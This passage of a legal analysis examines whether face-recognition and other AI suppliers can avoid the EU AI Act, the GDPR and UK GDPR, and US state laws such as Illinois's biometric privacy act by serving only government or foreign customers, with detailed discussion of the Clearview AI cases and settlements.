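The Act's rule on output used in the Union also covers foreign police. A foreign force that runs a face search on its own computers and sends the result to detectives in Lyon would ordinarily have a deployer's duties. European investigators would then have to ask their foreign partners to follow an EU product law, and many of those partners would refuse.

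Article 2(4) exempts public authorities of non-EU countries, and international organisations, when they use AI systems in the framework of international cooperation or agreements on law enforcement and judicial matters. The partner can be the Union or one or more member states, so an agreement between France and a single foreign country is enough. The word "cooperation" suggests that an established arrangement short of a treaty can qualify.

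The exemption applies only if the foreign country or organisation provides adequate safeguards for people's fundamental rights. The article does not define adequate safeguards. Recital 22 leaves the assessment to the authorities that supervise police and courts under the Act, so a foreign force's status could differ from one agreement to the next. The European police who receive the result remain responsible for using it lawfully.

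Private suppliers gain much less, because the article exempts public authorities and international organisations in their role as users. Under Recital 22, the exemption may also cover entities that a foreign country entrusts with specific tasks in support of the cooperation. An American company that runs searches for the American police under such an agreement could rely on this, at least for those searches. A company that only sold the police its software would have more difficulty, because selling a product is not obviously a task in support of judicial cooperation.

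An ordinary foreign supplier has a better argument from the same recital. The Act covers providers in non-EU countries if the output of their systems "is used in the Union". Read literally, that would include the American software company as soon as one result reached Lyon. But the recital uses the narrower phrase "intended to be used in the Union", and a company that sold its software for domestic policing in Ohio did not intend that. If the same company also sells in the EU, however, it is a provider there like any other, and its customers' exemption under Article 2(4) does not change that.

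### Systems built in Europe for governments elsewhere

A company based in the EU can develop a system there, sell it only to foreign governments, and in most cases have no duties under the Act. A provider's duties apply only if the system is supplied or first used in the Union, so development alone triggers none. The Article 5 prohibitions on selling have the same condition, so the company may export a product that it is forbidden to sell in the EU.

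The exemption covers exported software more reliably than exported services. The Act applies to every deployer established in the EU, wherever the results go. If the company ships a program to a ministry abroad, the ministry is the deployer and the Act does not apply to it. If the company's own analysts in Vienna run the searches and send the ministry only the names, the company is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority in the EU. The Act then applies even though every customer is foreign.

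The same distinction limits scraping. A company in the EU that uses an AI system to collect faces from the internet for a foreign client is using a prohibited system. It might argue that this is only product development, which the Act exempts, but that argument looks weak once it runs the system to deliver a database to a paying client. The company avoids this problem if it sells the scraping tool abroad and the client runs it there.

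The Act also has a gap when a European company's system is used abroad and the results are sent back to Europe. The rule on output used in the Union applies to providers and deployers located outside it. If a provider in Vienna has sold a system only abroad and its customer later sends results to Germany, the text covers the foreign customer but not the provider. A provider in Toronto might be covered in the same situation. The drafters are very unlikely to have meant to favour European exporters, and a court might read the Act's scope more broadly to prevent evasion.

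A company could try to exploit these limits. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines conduct that obeys the letter of the Act while defeating its purpose. In one example, all the AI is outside the EU and its output goes to a person who is also outside the EU, who then makes a decision that affects people in Europe. With face matching, an analyst abroad would look at the software's candidates and send a European client a single name. The company would then argue that the client had used a human judgement and no AI output.

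That argument should usually fail where the analyst only confirms the top match. According to Recital 22, the rule on output exists to prevent circumvention, and the analyst's answer still depends on the search. The argument is stronger where the analyst weighs the match against other evidence. Yew and colleagues admit that they are predicting behaviour that has been little documented so far. But they show that the incentive is considerable, citing estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for a system and raise development costs by up to 17 per cent.

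Human rights groups have objected to the export gap since the Act was in draft. Amnesty International's *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse*, a statement from the negotiations, accuses legislators of a double standard for promoting trustworthy AI while letting companies export systems too dangerous for Europeans. It cites surveillance technology from French, Swedish and Dutch companies in China's programmes against the Uyghurs, and Dutch cameras that police used in occupied East Jerusalem. These examples show that European companies have supplied abusive surveillance, but not that the Act's prohibitions would have covered the products, because a camera is not in itself an AI system.

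AlgorithmWatch, another campaign group, calls the gap a dangerous loophole. Both organisations joined EDRi's June 2026 paper, which repeats the complaint and urges the European Parliament to reject the amendment. The Parliament adopted the amendment on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The final regulation added prohibitions but no export rule, and none of its 47 recitals mentions exports.

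The legislators did not answer the critics in the Act's text, but its silence on foreign sales can be defended. The Act's stated purpose is to improve the EU's internal market, and its rules follow the pattern of product law, which protects people where the product is sold. Limits on foreign sales are more usually set through export controls, which have their own licensing system. This explains the Act's silence better than it justifies leaving the gap open. A separate EU trade regulation already bans the export of equipment whose only practical use is execution or torture. The EU could also ban the export of AI systems it considers incompatible with fundamental rights, without changing the AI Act.

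### The example vendor

At stage 2, the vendor sells its face-matching system to a defence ministry and to a police force in the EU. It is the provider of a high-risk system and must meet the Act's requirements from 2 December 2027. If it supplies the police before that date and leaves the design unchanged, it has until 2 August 2030. The Act already bans it from supplying a tool that fills the police database by untargeted scraping. The rules on authorising searches apply only to the police.

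If the vendor instead sells only to a police force outside the EU and delivers the software for the force to run itself, the Act does not apply to the vendor. It would apply if the vendor's staff ran the searches from an office in the EU. If the foreign force shares matches with European police, Article 2(4) can exempt the force, but a vendor based outside the EU might still have to show that it never intended its system's results to be used in the EU.

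## Can a company avoid data protection law by serving only foreign police?

A company based in Britain or the EU cannot avoid data protection law by selling only to foreign police. A company based elsewhere can argue that the law doesn't apply to it, and Clearview AI, an American face-search firm, has taken that argument further than any other company. Clearview won at first in Britain, then lost in the Upper Tribunal in *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025). It appealed, and the Court of Appeal heard the case in October 2026.

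The AI Act mostly doesn't cover exports, but data protection law applies according to where a company is and whose data it handles. Article 3(1) of the GDPR covers whatever a company does with personal data in the context of an EU office, even if every customer is abroad. Article 3(2) covers companies without an EU office if their processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the EU or monitoring their behaviour there. The UK GDPR, which Britain kept after Brexit, has the same rules for people in the UK. Clearview has no British office and sells nothing to the British public, so its case depended on whether it was involved in monitoring and whether its customers' work put it outside the law's scope.

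### The product and the fine

Clearview's programs copy images from public web pages. The software discards pictures without faces, turns each remaining face into a list of numbers, and stores similar lists close together so that searches run faster. It also keeps the address of each picture's original page, and often a caption, a profile name and the profile's description. A customer uploads a photograph and gets back up to 120 similar faces, each with a link to the original page and a coloured circle showing how close the likeness is. The customer decides whether any of them is the same person. In October 2022 the database held more than 20 billion images and was growing by an estimated 75 million a day. The law firm Ashfords, in *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026), puts the total above 60 billion.

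Clearview once had British customers, who ran 721 trial searches between June 2019 and March 2020. They included at least five law enforcement bodies, according to *Empty threats?*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters. *Clearview AI Is Facing A $23 Million Fine Over Facial Recognition*, a BuzzFeed News article, cites the outlet's earlier report that internal data listed people at the National Crime Agency and the Metropolitan Police as having access. Another law firm, Travers Smith, lists the Ministry of Defence as a former client. By the time the regulator acted, Clearview had left Britain and was selling to police and security bodies, and to their private contractors, in the United States and in countries including Panama, Brazil and Mexico.

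In May 2022 the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, fined Clearview £7,552,800. He also ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data and to delete what it had. He found, among other breaches, that Clearview had no lawful basis for using people's faces, had not told them, and had never assessed the risks to them. The fine was less than half the £17 million his office had threatened the previous November. According to Computer Weekly, Clearview's lawyer, Lee Wolosky, said the company did no business in the UK and was outside the Commissioner's jurisdiction.

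### The first ruling, for Clearview

The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the Commissioner's decisions, ruled for Clearview in October 2023. It accepted that Clearview's customers monitored people's behaviour, and that Clearview's own work was closely enough connected with this monitoring to fall within the law's territorial reach. But it held that the work was part of an activity outside the scope of EU law, which Article 2(2)(a) of the GDPR excludes. It relied mainly on its finding that all of Clearview's customers carried out law enforcement or national security functions and used the service for that purpose. Clearview's general counsel, Jack Mulcaire, had testified to this, and the Commissioner had produced no evidence to the contrary.

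The Commissioner objected that only Clearview's own choice stopped it from serving private customers. In paragraph 147 of its decision, the tribunal agreed that nothing prevented Clearview from selling to commercial clients in future. But it saw no present intention to do so, and it judged jurisdiction on the service as it stood when the Commissioner issued his notices.

This came very close to a customer-based exemption. If the reasoning had survived, Clearview could have escaped the GDPR by dropping its last private client, and would have been covered again once it accepted a new one, even if it kept copying the same faces from the same pages. The tribunal also used the customer restriction against Clearview. It held that Clearview was a joint controller of each search, partly because the company helped decide the search's purpose by allowing only police and security work. Tighter limits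 on customers' purposes therefore make it harder for a company to argue that it is only a processor.

### Why the Upper Tribunal reversed it

Three judges of the Upper Tribunal overturned the decision on 6 October 2025. They found no explanation of how a finding about the customers led to a conclusion about Clearview, and called that step a non sequitur. They therefore had to interpret Article 2(2)(a) themselves.

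Everyone in the case agreed that Britain could not regulate the foreign police forces, but they disagreed about why. The Commissioner read Article 2(2)(a) as excluding everything beyond the EU's power to regulate, including the acts of foreign states. Privacy International argued that the provision deals only with the division of powers between the EU and its members, and that international law protects foreign states independently of the GDPR. Clearview read the provision much more broadly, as shielding private companies whose work is bound up with a foreign state's functions. It argued that regulating those companies would mean indirectly regulating the state.

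The judges adopted Privacy International's reading. The Court of Justice had already held that courts must interpret the exceptions in Article 2(2) strictly. In *Schrems II* (2020), a partly similar case, Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending users' data to its American parent, which American security agencies could compel to hand it over. The Court held that the GDPR covered the transfer because two companies were making it for commercial purposes. The ruling bound the British judges because it predated the end of the Brexit transition.

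Clearview's counsel, Anya Proops KC, had compared EU law to the rules of a members' club, which bind only the members. The judges liked the comparison but thought it counted against her, since a club would have little reason to write a rule about outsiders. She also made the fair objection that Article 2(2)(a) seems to add nothing on Privacy International's reading, because the treaties already reserve national security to the member states. The judges replied that a provision may exist simply to reassure the member states. Clearview's reading required a less likely purpose, which was to protect private companies that international law left the legislators free to regulate. The judges found no sign of that aim in the GDPR.

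Proops then argued that Clearview's activity merges with its customer's when an officer uploads a photograph. She called the two activities "two sides of the same coin", because the upload starts the search and the search serves the officer's investigation. The judges disagreed. They saw two parties doing separate jobs in sequence, since the officer chooses the photograph, Clearview searches the database, and neither takes part in the other's job. In their view this was no more a merger than any other exchange of electronic data between two parties.

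They also asked why only the moment of upload should count. Clearview collects and sorts images of faces beforehand, and the customer uses the results afterwards. This seems the strongest reason for rejecting the argument, because most people in the database will never interest a police force in Panama, and Clearview would hold their images even if no officer ever ran a search.

### Comity, and the case of an agent

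Comity, the principle that one state's law should not interfere with another state's sovereign acts, could have protected Clearview even without the exclusion in Article 2(2)(a). In Britain, the State Immunity Act 1978 extends a state's immunity to separate bodies, which can include private companies. A separate body is immune only if it acted in the exercise of sovereign authority, in circumstances where the state itself would have been immune.

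Proops relied on a 2007 Court of Appeal case in which a mining company had deposited unrefined gold with Mongolia's central bank, which exported some of it to a Canadian bullion bank. The mining company sued the bullion bank in London and lost, because the bullion bank was acting as the central bank's agent and shared its immunity. The Upper Tribunal accepted this but found no authority for extending immunity to a company that sells a service independently on commercial terms, even if the service helps with policing or national security.

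Clearview did not claim to be anyone's agent, and it would have struggled to do so. An agent acts for someone else, usually under instructions, but Clearview stressed elsewhere in the case that it was independent of its customers and said it could not know what they did with their search results. Distancing itself from its customers' monitoring weakened any claim to share their immunity.

The ruling therefore leaves open the position of a company that really is a state's servant or agent. Privacy International's *Tribunal Confirms Clearview AI Bound by GDPR* describes the ruling as confirming that working closely with foreign law enforcement doesn't free a private company from data protection law. That is right, but being a state's agent involves more than working closely with it. If a foreign ministry hired a company to search the ministry's own photographs, told it which faces to look for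 and controlled what happened to the results, that company would have a much better claim to immunity than Clearview. It would still have to show that the work was sovereign in character, because British courts classify an act by its nature, not its motive. A company that had scraped billions of faces before any state hired it would struggle to attribute the scraping to that state.

A company could also struggle to prove that it qualifies for immunity. Some of Clearview's clients were private contractors, and the First-tier Tribunal had accepted that they carried out state functions. The Upper Tribunal considered that finding too vague to support immunity. The Commissioner had argued that a court would need to know which tasks each contractor performed and on what terms it worked for the state. A company that appeals against a British data protection fine bears the burden of proof, so it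 would have to produce this evidence itself. Contracts with foreign security services are often secret, and the customer may refuse to let a British court see them.

### Monitoring without anyone watching

The Commissioner still had to show that Clearview fell within the law's territorial reach. The First-tier Tribunal had held that a description of behaviour needs a verb, so smoking, driving or meeting a friend counts as behaviour but a person's height or name does not. The Tribunal concluded that Clearview's customers monitored behaviour, while Clearview only sorted faces mathematically.

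The Upper Tribunal took a broader view, holding that a company monitors people if it automatically collects and sorts data about them so that someone can later profile them, even if no human looks at the data. The judges agreed with the Commissioner's counsel that a hotel that records everyone crossing its lobby is monitoring them even if nobody plays the recording, because the hotel makes it in case someone needs it. The evidence included nearly a hundred pages that Clearview had compiled about one man, with pictures that showed him, among other things, with a child, smoking, carrying a handgun, and in police mugshots. Clearview objected that it does not arrange its data by behaviour. The judges answered that anyone who wants to monitor people would arrange the data by person, as Clearview does.

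The judges also held that even if Clearview did not monitor anyone itself, its processing related to its customers' monitoring, and the GDPR does not require the same company to do the processing and the monitoring. In a similar example in European regulators' guidance, the GDPR covers an American firm that maintains an app that a Canadian developer uses to monitor people in the EU. Proops conceded that Clearview would be in "grave difficulty" if the words of Article 3 had their ordinary meaning, but she argued that comity required a narrower one. She added that monitoring by a foreign state is outside the GDPR and so cannot bring a supplier within it. The judges disagreed, because Article 3 does not require the customer's monitoring to be within the GDPR.

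Clearview also could not avoid the law on the ground that foreign police rarely look for people in Britain. The First-tier Tribunal had thought it more likely than not that some customers had monitored people there, and the Upper Tribunal found that the law sets no minimum amount of monitoring. The scale of the monitoring may affect the size of a fine, but not whether the Commissioner has jurisdiction.

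The broad definition of monitoring is the part of the ruling most open to challenge. In *Soriano v Forensic News* (2021), a case about online articles, the Court of Appeal had said that merely collecting information about someone's behaviour might not count as monitoring. The Upper Tribunal distinguished Clearview on the ground that it also analyses and sorts what it collects. But many other businesses do the same, and an overseas company that compiles profiles of professionals from public web pages for recruiters would probably meet the definition too.

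The ruling settled only whether the Commissioner had jurisdiction. The case was to return to the First-tier Tribunal, which would decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine was justified. The Commissioner also tried to base his jurisdiction on the 721 British searches, but the judges dismissed that ground because he had not pursued it properly before the lower tribunal.

### The Court of Appeal

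Clearview got permission to appeal in December 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. It had not published a judgment by early December. Clearview's written argument is not public, so its grounds of appeal are known mainly from that of Privacy International, which supports the regulator. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, summarises the grounds and warns that the account comes from an opponent.

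The appeal raises three issues:

- whether Clearview itself monitors the behaviour of people in the UK;
- whether its processing relates to monitoring by its customers;
- whether that processing escapes the UK GDPR because it is part of a service to foreign states.

According to Privacy International, Clearview can win its appeal only if it wins on the first issue and on either the second or the third. The court could therefore decide the case without addressing the effect of having only foreign state customers. If it reaches the third issue and Clearview wins, an overseas supplier that does no monitoring of its own could avoid the UK GDPR by serving only foreign states.

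Only part of Clearview's argument is available. The company claims that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). It is represented by the same three barristers as in the tribunal below (Crane, 2026, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*), where they argued that the GDPR is an exceptionally heavy burden, that a foreign company cannot know how each customer uses its results, and that Parliament and the EU would have used plainer words if they had meant the law to reach so far. Privacy International replies that only states have immunity, and notes that Clearview does not claim any for its own activities.

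The warning about deletion is plausible. Clearview estimated in 2022 that only about 2 per cent of its images carried data on where the camera was, so it cannot easily tell which faces belong to people in Britain. Partial measures are possible, since Clearview blocked images with data linking them to Illinois after a settlement there. But similar measures for Britain would miss a photograph of a Londoner on an American website. This difficulty may justify softening the order, but it is a weak reason for a court to deny that the regulator has jurisdiction.

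### Police and intelligence services at home

A company that serves its own country's police would have to rely on a different exclusion. Article 2(2)(d) of the GDPR leaves police work to the Law Enforcement Directive (in Britain, to Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018), but it covers only processing "by competent authorities". A private firm counts as a competent authority only if the law entrusts it with public authority and public powers, and an ordinary contract to supply software does not meet that test.

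A supplier that hosts a police force's custody pictures and searches them on its behalf is a processor under the law enforcement rules. It needs a written contract, must follow the force's instructions and must keep the data secure. If the supplier searches a database it built for itself, the GDPR covers the collection.

The Commissioner pointed out that if a customer's exclusion from the GDPR passed to its supplier, as Clearview argued, a British police force would still be bound by the law enforcement rules but Clearview would be bound by no data protection law at all. The Upper Tribunal did not need to decide whether this would be absurd, but it agreed that the results could be surprising.

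Article 2(2)(a) applies directly to an EU intelligence service, so a supplier to one has a better argument than Clearview had. The exclusion for police covers only processing by competent authorities, but Article 2(2)(a) mentions no particular body. In the Austrian parliamentary case, the Court of Justice said that the Article 2(2)(a) exclusion depends on the category of activity, not on whether the people involved are public or private. A contractor that searches an intelligence service's own files could therefore argue that it is taking part in an excluded activity.

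Strong authority weighs against the contractor's argument. In the same judgment the Court described the excluded processing as something that state authorities carry out, and in *La Quadrature du Net* it had kept telecommunications companies under EU law when they stored data for security purposes. But unlike those companies, the contractor would see the files only because the service provided them. Its argument is therefore reasonable but untested. The argument would be far weaker for a company that had scraped the faces itself.

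British data protection law is harder to avoid. The UK GDPR expressly covers activities that used to fall outside EU law. It excludes processing covered by Part 4 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which sets separate, lighter rules for MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, including duties for their processors. The exclusion that Clearview relied on survives only in Article 3(2A), which concerns companies without a British establishment, so a company based in Manchester cannot use it.

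The Manchester company might use section 26 of the 2018 Act, which lifts many of the UK GDPR's duties where national security or defence requires it. The exemption is not limited to public bodies, so a defence contractor could invoke it. But the contractor would have to show why it needed relief from each particular duty, not just that it had military customers, and it would still need a lawful basis for using the data.

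### Fines without payment

Regulators elsewhere in Europe considered jurisdiction before the British courts did. Privacy International and other groups complained about Clearview in five countries in 2021, and the regulators there found its conduct illegal. Travers Smith notes that the Italian regulator rejected Clearview's argument that EU law did not apply to it. Four EU regulators have fined the company.

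| Country | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France | April 2023 | €5.2 million for disobeying the earlier order |
| Netherlands | Announced September 2024 | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more for continued violations |

These fines total almost €96 million, not counting the extra Dutch penalty. Clearview is not known to have paid any of them. Austria's regulator also ruled against Clearview in 2023 but imposed no fine.

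Clearview can ignore the fines because it has no office in Europe, and the courts of one country generally do not collect fines for another. Proops had argued to the Upper Tribunal that lawmakers seldom intend to regulate people abroad because the attempt is usually futile. The judges rejected this as a guide to the GDPR, which states plainly that it applies to companies abroad, but the argument has proved largely accurate about enforcement.

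Campaigners have therefore turned to criminal law. In October 2025 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its managers. Austria has criminal penalties for some data protection offences, and a manager who might be arrested on a trip to Europe has more to fear than a company with no European bank account. The prosecutors decide whether to bring charges.

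The Canadian record is similar. In February 2021 the federal privacy commissioner and those of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta found that Clearview had collected Canadians' faces unlawfully. Clearview, whose Canadian customers had included the national police, had withdrawn from the country in 2020 and argued that Canadian law no longer applied to it. In December 2021 the three provinces ordered it to stop collecting residents' images and delete those it held. The Supreme Court of British Columbia upheld that province's order in December 2024. In May 2025 an Alberta court also confirmed jurisdiction over Clearview, but it found that Alberta's consent rules violated freedom of expression by restricting the use of public information on the internet too severely. Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope* reported that Clearview was still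 pursuing an appeal in Canada that autumn.

Regulators have more power when the customer is in their jurisdiction. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor for using Clearview unlawfully. No European regulator can fine a police force in Panama. Serving only foreign police therefore gives a company some practical protection, even if it gives no legal exemption, provided the company also keeps its staff and money outside Europe. But the company gives up most of the European market and may have to keep defending itself in court.

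### The example vendor

The vendor's position depends mainly on whose photographs it handles. If it only supplies software that customers run on their own photographs, it has no data protection duties for their searches at any stage. If it hosts customers' photographs and follows their instructions, at stage 1 it can argue in the EU that it shares the defence ministry's exclusion, while in Britain the UK GDPR applies unless section 26 lifts a particular duty. At stage 2 it is also a processor for the police under the law enforcement rules, and at stage 3 for the security firm under the GDPR. If it fills its own database with scraped faces of people in Britain or the EU, it is a controller under the UK or EU GDPR at all three stages. On the Upper Tribunal's reasoning, it would still be a controller if it moved abroad and sold only to foreign governments.

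## Do American laws exempt government contractors?

Some American laws exempt government contractors, but usually only for particular work they do for a government. A contractor therefore gains less than it might expect by turning private customers away. The clearest example is the exemption in Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act. Clearview began to rely on that exemption in 2020, two years before Britain fined it.

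### The Illinois exemption

The Act requires a private company to notify people and get their written consent before it collects their fingerprints or scans their faces. People whose data a company collects unlawfully can sue for $1,000 or more each, so a database of millions of faces could bankrupt its owner.

Section 25(e) frees contractors of state and local governments from these duties, but only "when working for that State agency or local unit of government". Some employers facing lawsuits over fingerprint scans argued that "when" refers only to time. If so, a company with any current government contract could ignore the Act in everything it did.

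The Illinois Appellate Court rejected that reading in *Thomas v. Cornerstone Services, LLC* (2026). Cornerstone, which supports people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, had allegedly passed its employees' fingerprint data to a payroll company without their consent. It received more than $23 million a year from the state's Department of Human Services, and such payments made up 60 to 73 per cent of its revenue. The court held that a contractor need not work exclusively for government to be exempt, but that the exemption covers only what it does within the scope of its government contract. Cornerstone warned that it would have to separate parts of its workforce, but the court replied that the statute was plain and that a company can always comply by getting consent.

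A federal trial court had applied the same test a year earlier in *Payton v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2025). The railway had scanned truck drivers' fingerprints at its freight terminals. It argued that its contract to run commuter trains on the same tracks made it exempt, but the judge found that the contract had nothing to do with truck drivers. He also rejected an exemption based on its contracts to improve bridges and crossings, one of them in a small town over 300 miles from the Chicago terminals. Both courts contrasted their cases with an unpublished 2022 decision about Chicago's Navy Pier. The company that ran the pier for a public authority was exempt when it fingerprinted its staff, because it employed them to carry out its contract to run the pier.

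The question is not fully settled, because the Illinois Supreme Court has not interpreted the clause. In October 2025, the Northern District of Illinois let Union Pacific ask a federal appeals court to review its ruling. The district court acknowledged that both readings were reasonable. The later *Thomas* decision makes the railway's reading harder to defend, since federal courts give great weight to how state appeals courts read state law.

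*Thomas* removes most of a contractor's reason to refuse private customers. A contractor can keep them and still be exempt for its government work. If it drops them, the Act still covers anything it does outside its government contracts. At most, a company with only government customers will find it easier to show that a given scan was part of its government work.

Section 25(e) also leaves unclear which governments count. It does not mention federal agencies, and *Payton* left open whether work for the Postal Service and the Defense Department qualified. "State agency" most naturally means an agency of Illinois, whose legislature wrote the Act. A supplier to the Indiana police could argue that the clause lacks the words "of this State" and that police forces investigate crimes together across state lines. That argument is weaker for suppliers to federal agencies, which are not state agencies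 or local units of government on any ordinary reading.

### Clearview drops its private customers

Clearview's early customers included many organizations besides the police forces it described in public. BuzzFeed News' *Clearview AI Says It Will No Longer Provide Facial Recognition* reports that more than 2,200 police departments, agencies and companies in 27 countries had used its search tool. The companies included Macy's, Walmart and Bank of America. Some private users were among the most active, including a security firm that ran more than 3,600 searches.

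After a *New York Times* exposé in January 2020, people in several states sued Clearview. In May, to avoid an injunction, the company told a federal court in Illinois that it was cancelling the account of every customer not associated with a government body. Biometric Update's *U.S. district court gets Clearview AI's attention* reports that by August Clearview was claiming the contractor exemption, arguing that it had worked only as a law enforcement contractor since May.

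But in the same May filing, Clearview said it was also cancelling every account belonging to an entity based in Illinois. More than 105 Illinois entities had used the tool, most of them local police departments, and the Chicago police had paid $49,875 for two years of access for 30 people. Clearview gave up the customers that section 25(e) most plainly covers. After that, it could be exempt only if a court accepted that the clause also covers work for federal agencies or for other states.

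In March 2022 Clearview asked the federal court to declare its current business exempt from Illinois's privacy law. MediaPost's *Clearview Says Current Facial-Recognition Practices Exempt From Illinois Privacy Law* reports that Clearview argued all its customers were government agencies and it had created every face template then in use while acting as their agent. Even if the court had agreed, Clearview would still have faced claims over its earlier sales to private companies.

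No court is known to have decided whether Clearview's government-only business was exempt. The federal judge, Sharon Johnson Coleman, allowed most of the lawsuit to proceed in February 2022. She also found that two of Clearview's co-defendants (its general counsel and an associated company) had waived the exemption, and she declined to reconsider that finding in *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2022). Her finding concerned how those two had conducted their defence, so it does little to clarify what the exemption covers.

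Under the test that *Thomas* later adopted, Clearview would have had to connect the scanning of each face to a government contract. It could argue that agencies pay to search a large and current database, so building one is part of the job, just as hiring staff was part of running Navy Pier. But no single agency asked for the whole collection. Clearview scans billions of faces on its own initiative and offers the result to any agency that subscribes. A contract with one sheriff's office seems a poor reason to exempt all of that scanning, much as one railway crossing did not exempt Union Pacific's freight terminals.

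### The settlement with the ACLU

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, and five other organisations had brought a separate case in an Illinois state court. Clearview also relied on section 25(e) in a counterclaim there. The parties settled in May 2022, and the judge approved the terms in the *Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc* (2022) without ruling on the exemption.

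The terms in the ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* treat customers very differently:

| Customer | Access to Clearview's face database |
|---|---|
| Private companies and individuals anywhere in the United States | Permanently banned, unless the Illinois Act's own exemptions apply or Clearview meets its consent rules |
| Illinois state and local agencies, and contractors working for them in Illinois | Banned until May 2027 |
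| Private companies located in Illinois | Banned until May 2027 even where the Act would allow access |
| Federal agencies, including their offices in Illinois | Allowed |
| State and local agencies elsewhere | Allowed |
| Contractors supporting federal agencies or those of other states | Allowed for authorised work under their contracts |

The agreement states three times that it does not limit Clearview's work for federal agencies and other states. A private firm can therefore still search the database under a contract with one of those agencies. The ban covers only access to the database, so it does not stop Clearview from selling private companies face-matching software to run on their own pictures.

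The terms on deletion favour government customers even more directly. Clearview agreed to delete the face templates it had made before it stopped selling to private customers, but it may recreate them whenever it is operating under an exemption in section 25 or complying with the Act's consent rules. Clearview stated in the agreement that it was already exempt, and the ACLU and its fellow plaintiffs accepted that recreating the templates on that basis would not breach the settlement. As far as these plaintiffs are concerned, Clearview could therefore rebuild the same templates from the same photographs because it had changed its customers.

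They had reasons to accept this, since a win at trial was uncertain and the settlement permanently stopped shops, landlords and stalkers from searching the database in most circumstances. It also gave Illinois residents a way to block search results that include their photographs. The ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies* stresses that Clearview cannot use the contractor exemption within Illinois for five years. Clearview also called the outcome "a huge win", according to Biometric Update's *Clearview settles biometric data privacy lawsuit with ACLU*. It had said two years earlier that it was giving up private customers, and its chief executive had already announced a focus on federal agencies for 2022, as The Record's *Clearview AI agrees to block US commercial access* notes. The settlement made the company's withdrawal from the private market permanent but still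 let it sell to federal agencies.

It also made further restrictions harder to obtain. In the federal class action, Clearview offered the people in its database a payment equivalent to a 23 per cent stake in the company, but no new limits on its business. Two class members objected. Writing for the federal appeals court in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, Hamilton (2026) said that the ACLU settlement had "blunted" the strongest claims for an injunction and that the company was unlikely to agree to give up its business model. The court still rejected the deal in July 2026, because people outside four favoured states would receive the smallest share and had no separate representation. The claims over Clearview's conduct are therefore unresolved again, six years after the company said it was dropping its private customers.

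Clearview's position may improve when the Illinois ban ends in May 2027. It could then sell to Illinois police forces, and its searches for them would fit the words of section 25(e). The ACLU and its fellow plaintiffs promised not to sue over this business, and can ask to modify that promise only if the ban has expired and a change in the law restricts such sales. Other Illinois residents made no such promise, and could still argue that a contract to search the database does not cover scanning everyone in it.

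### Exemptions in state AI laws

Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in 2024. It regulated high-risk systems, meaning those that make or substantially influence important decisions on matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. It exempted developers and deployers that performed work under, or in connection with, a contract with the federal Commerce Department, the Defense Department or NASA. The exemption did not cover work on systems used in decisions about employment or housing. A company that built software to rank civilian job applicants for the Defense Department would therefore have had to comply, as it would under the EU AI Act.

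Colorado's exemption was customer-based with a purpose-based limit. Its loose wording described the person doing the work, so a company could have argued that one small NASA contract exempted its unrelated products too. That argument failed in *Thomas*, but the Illinois clause contains the words "when working for", which the Colorado clause lacked. The exemption also listed only a few agencies, so it did not cover suppliers to the Justice Department or to local police forces.

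The clause never took effect, because Colorado replaced the Act in May 2026, a few weeks before it was due to start, according to Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm. The new law applies from 1 January 2027 to automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. A legal challenge by xAI, the developer of Grok, could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law also drops the duty to carry out impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). It should barely affect a contractor that does no work on such decisions, whoever its customers are.

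California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a narrower exemption for federal contracts. The law regulates developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. If such a developer has a contract with a federal body, the law exempts it only from duties that strictly conflict with the contract's terms. For example, if an intelligence agency bought a model under a contract that forbade the developer to reveal the model's existence, the developer would be exempt from publishing the report that SB 53 requires when it supplies a new model. It would still have to protect whistleblowers and publish its general safety framework.

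A developer and a friendly agency could try to exploit this clause by writing a broad secrecy term into their contract, which would create an avoidable conflict with the law. The word "strictly" gives a court some basis for resisting this, for example by asking whether the developer could have satisfied both the law and the contract by leaving out sensitive details. SB 53 allows developers to redact published documents to protect national security, so a true conflict should be rare.

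New York's RAISE Act also covers the largest models. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 exempted universities doing academic research but had no general exemption for government suppliers. The governor signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

Texas takes almost the opposite approach to Illinois. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, puts extra limits on state and local agencies. They may not use AI to identify people from biometric data, or from pictures gathered online, without consent if gathering the data would infringe those people's legal rights. A face-search company that sold only to Texas police would therefore be selling to the most restricted customers. But the same law amended the state's older biometric privacy statute to exempt AI systems developed or deployed to prevent, detect or investigate illegal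 activity. That exemption depends on the system's purpose, so a private security firm looking for thieves can rely on it just as a police force can.

### Laws that apply because of computing power

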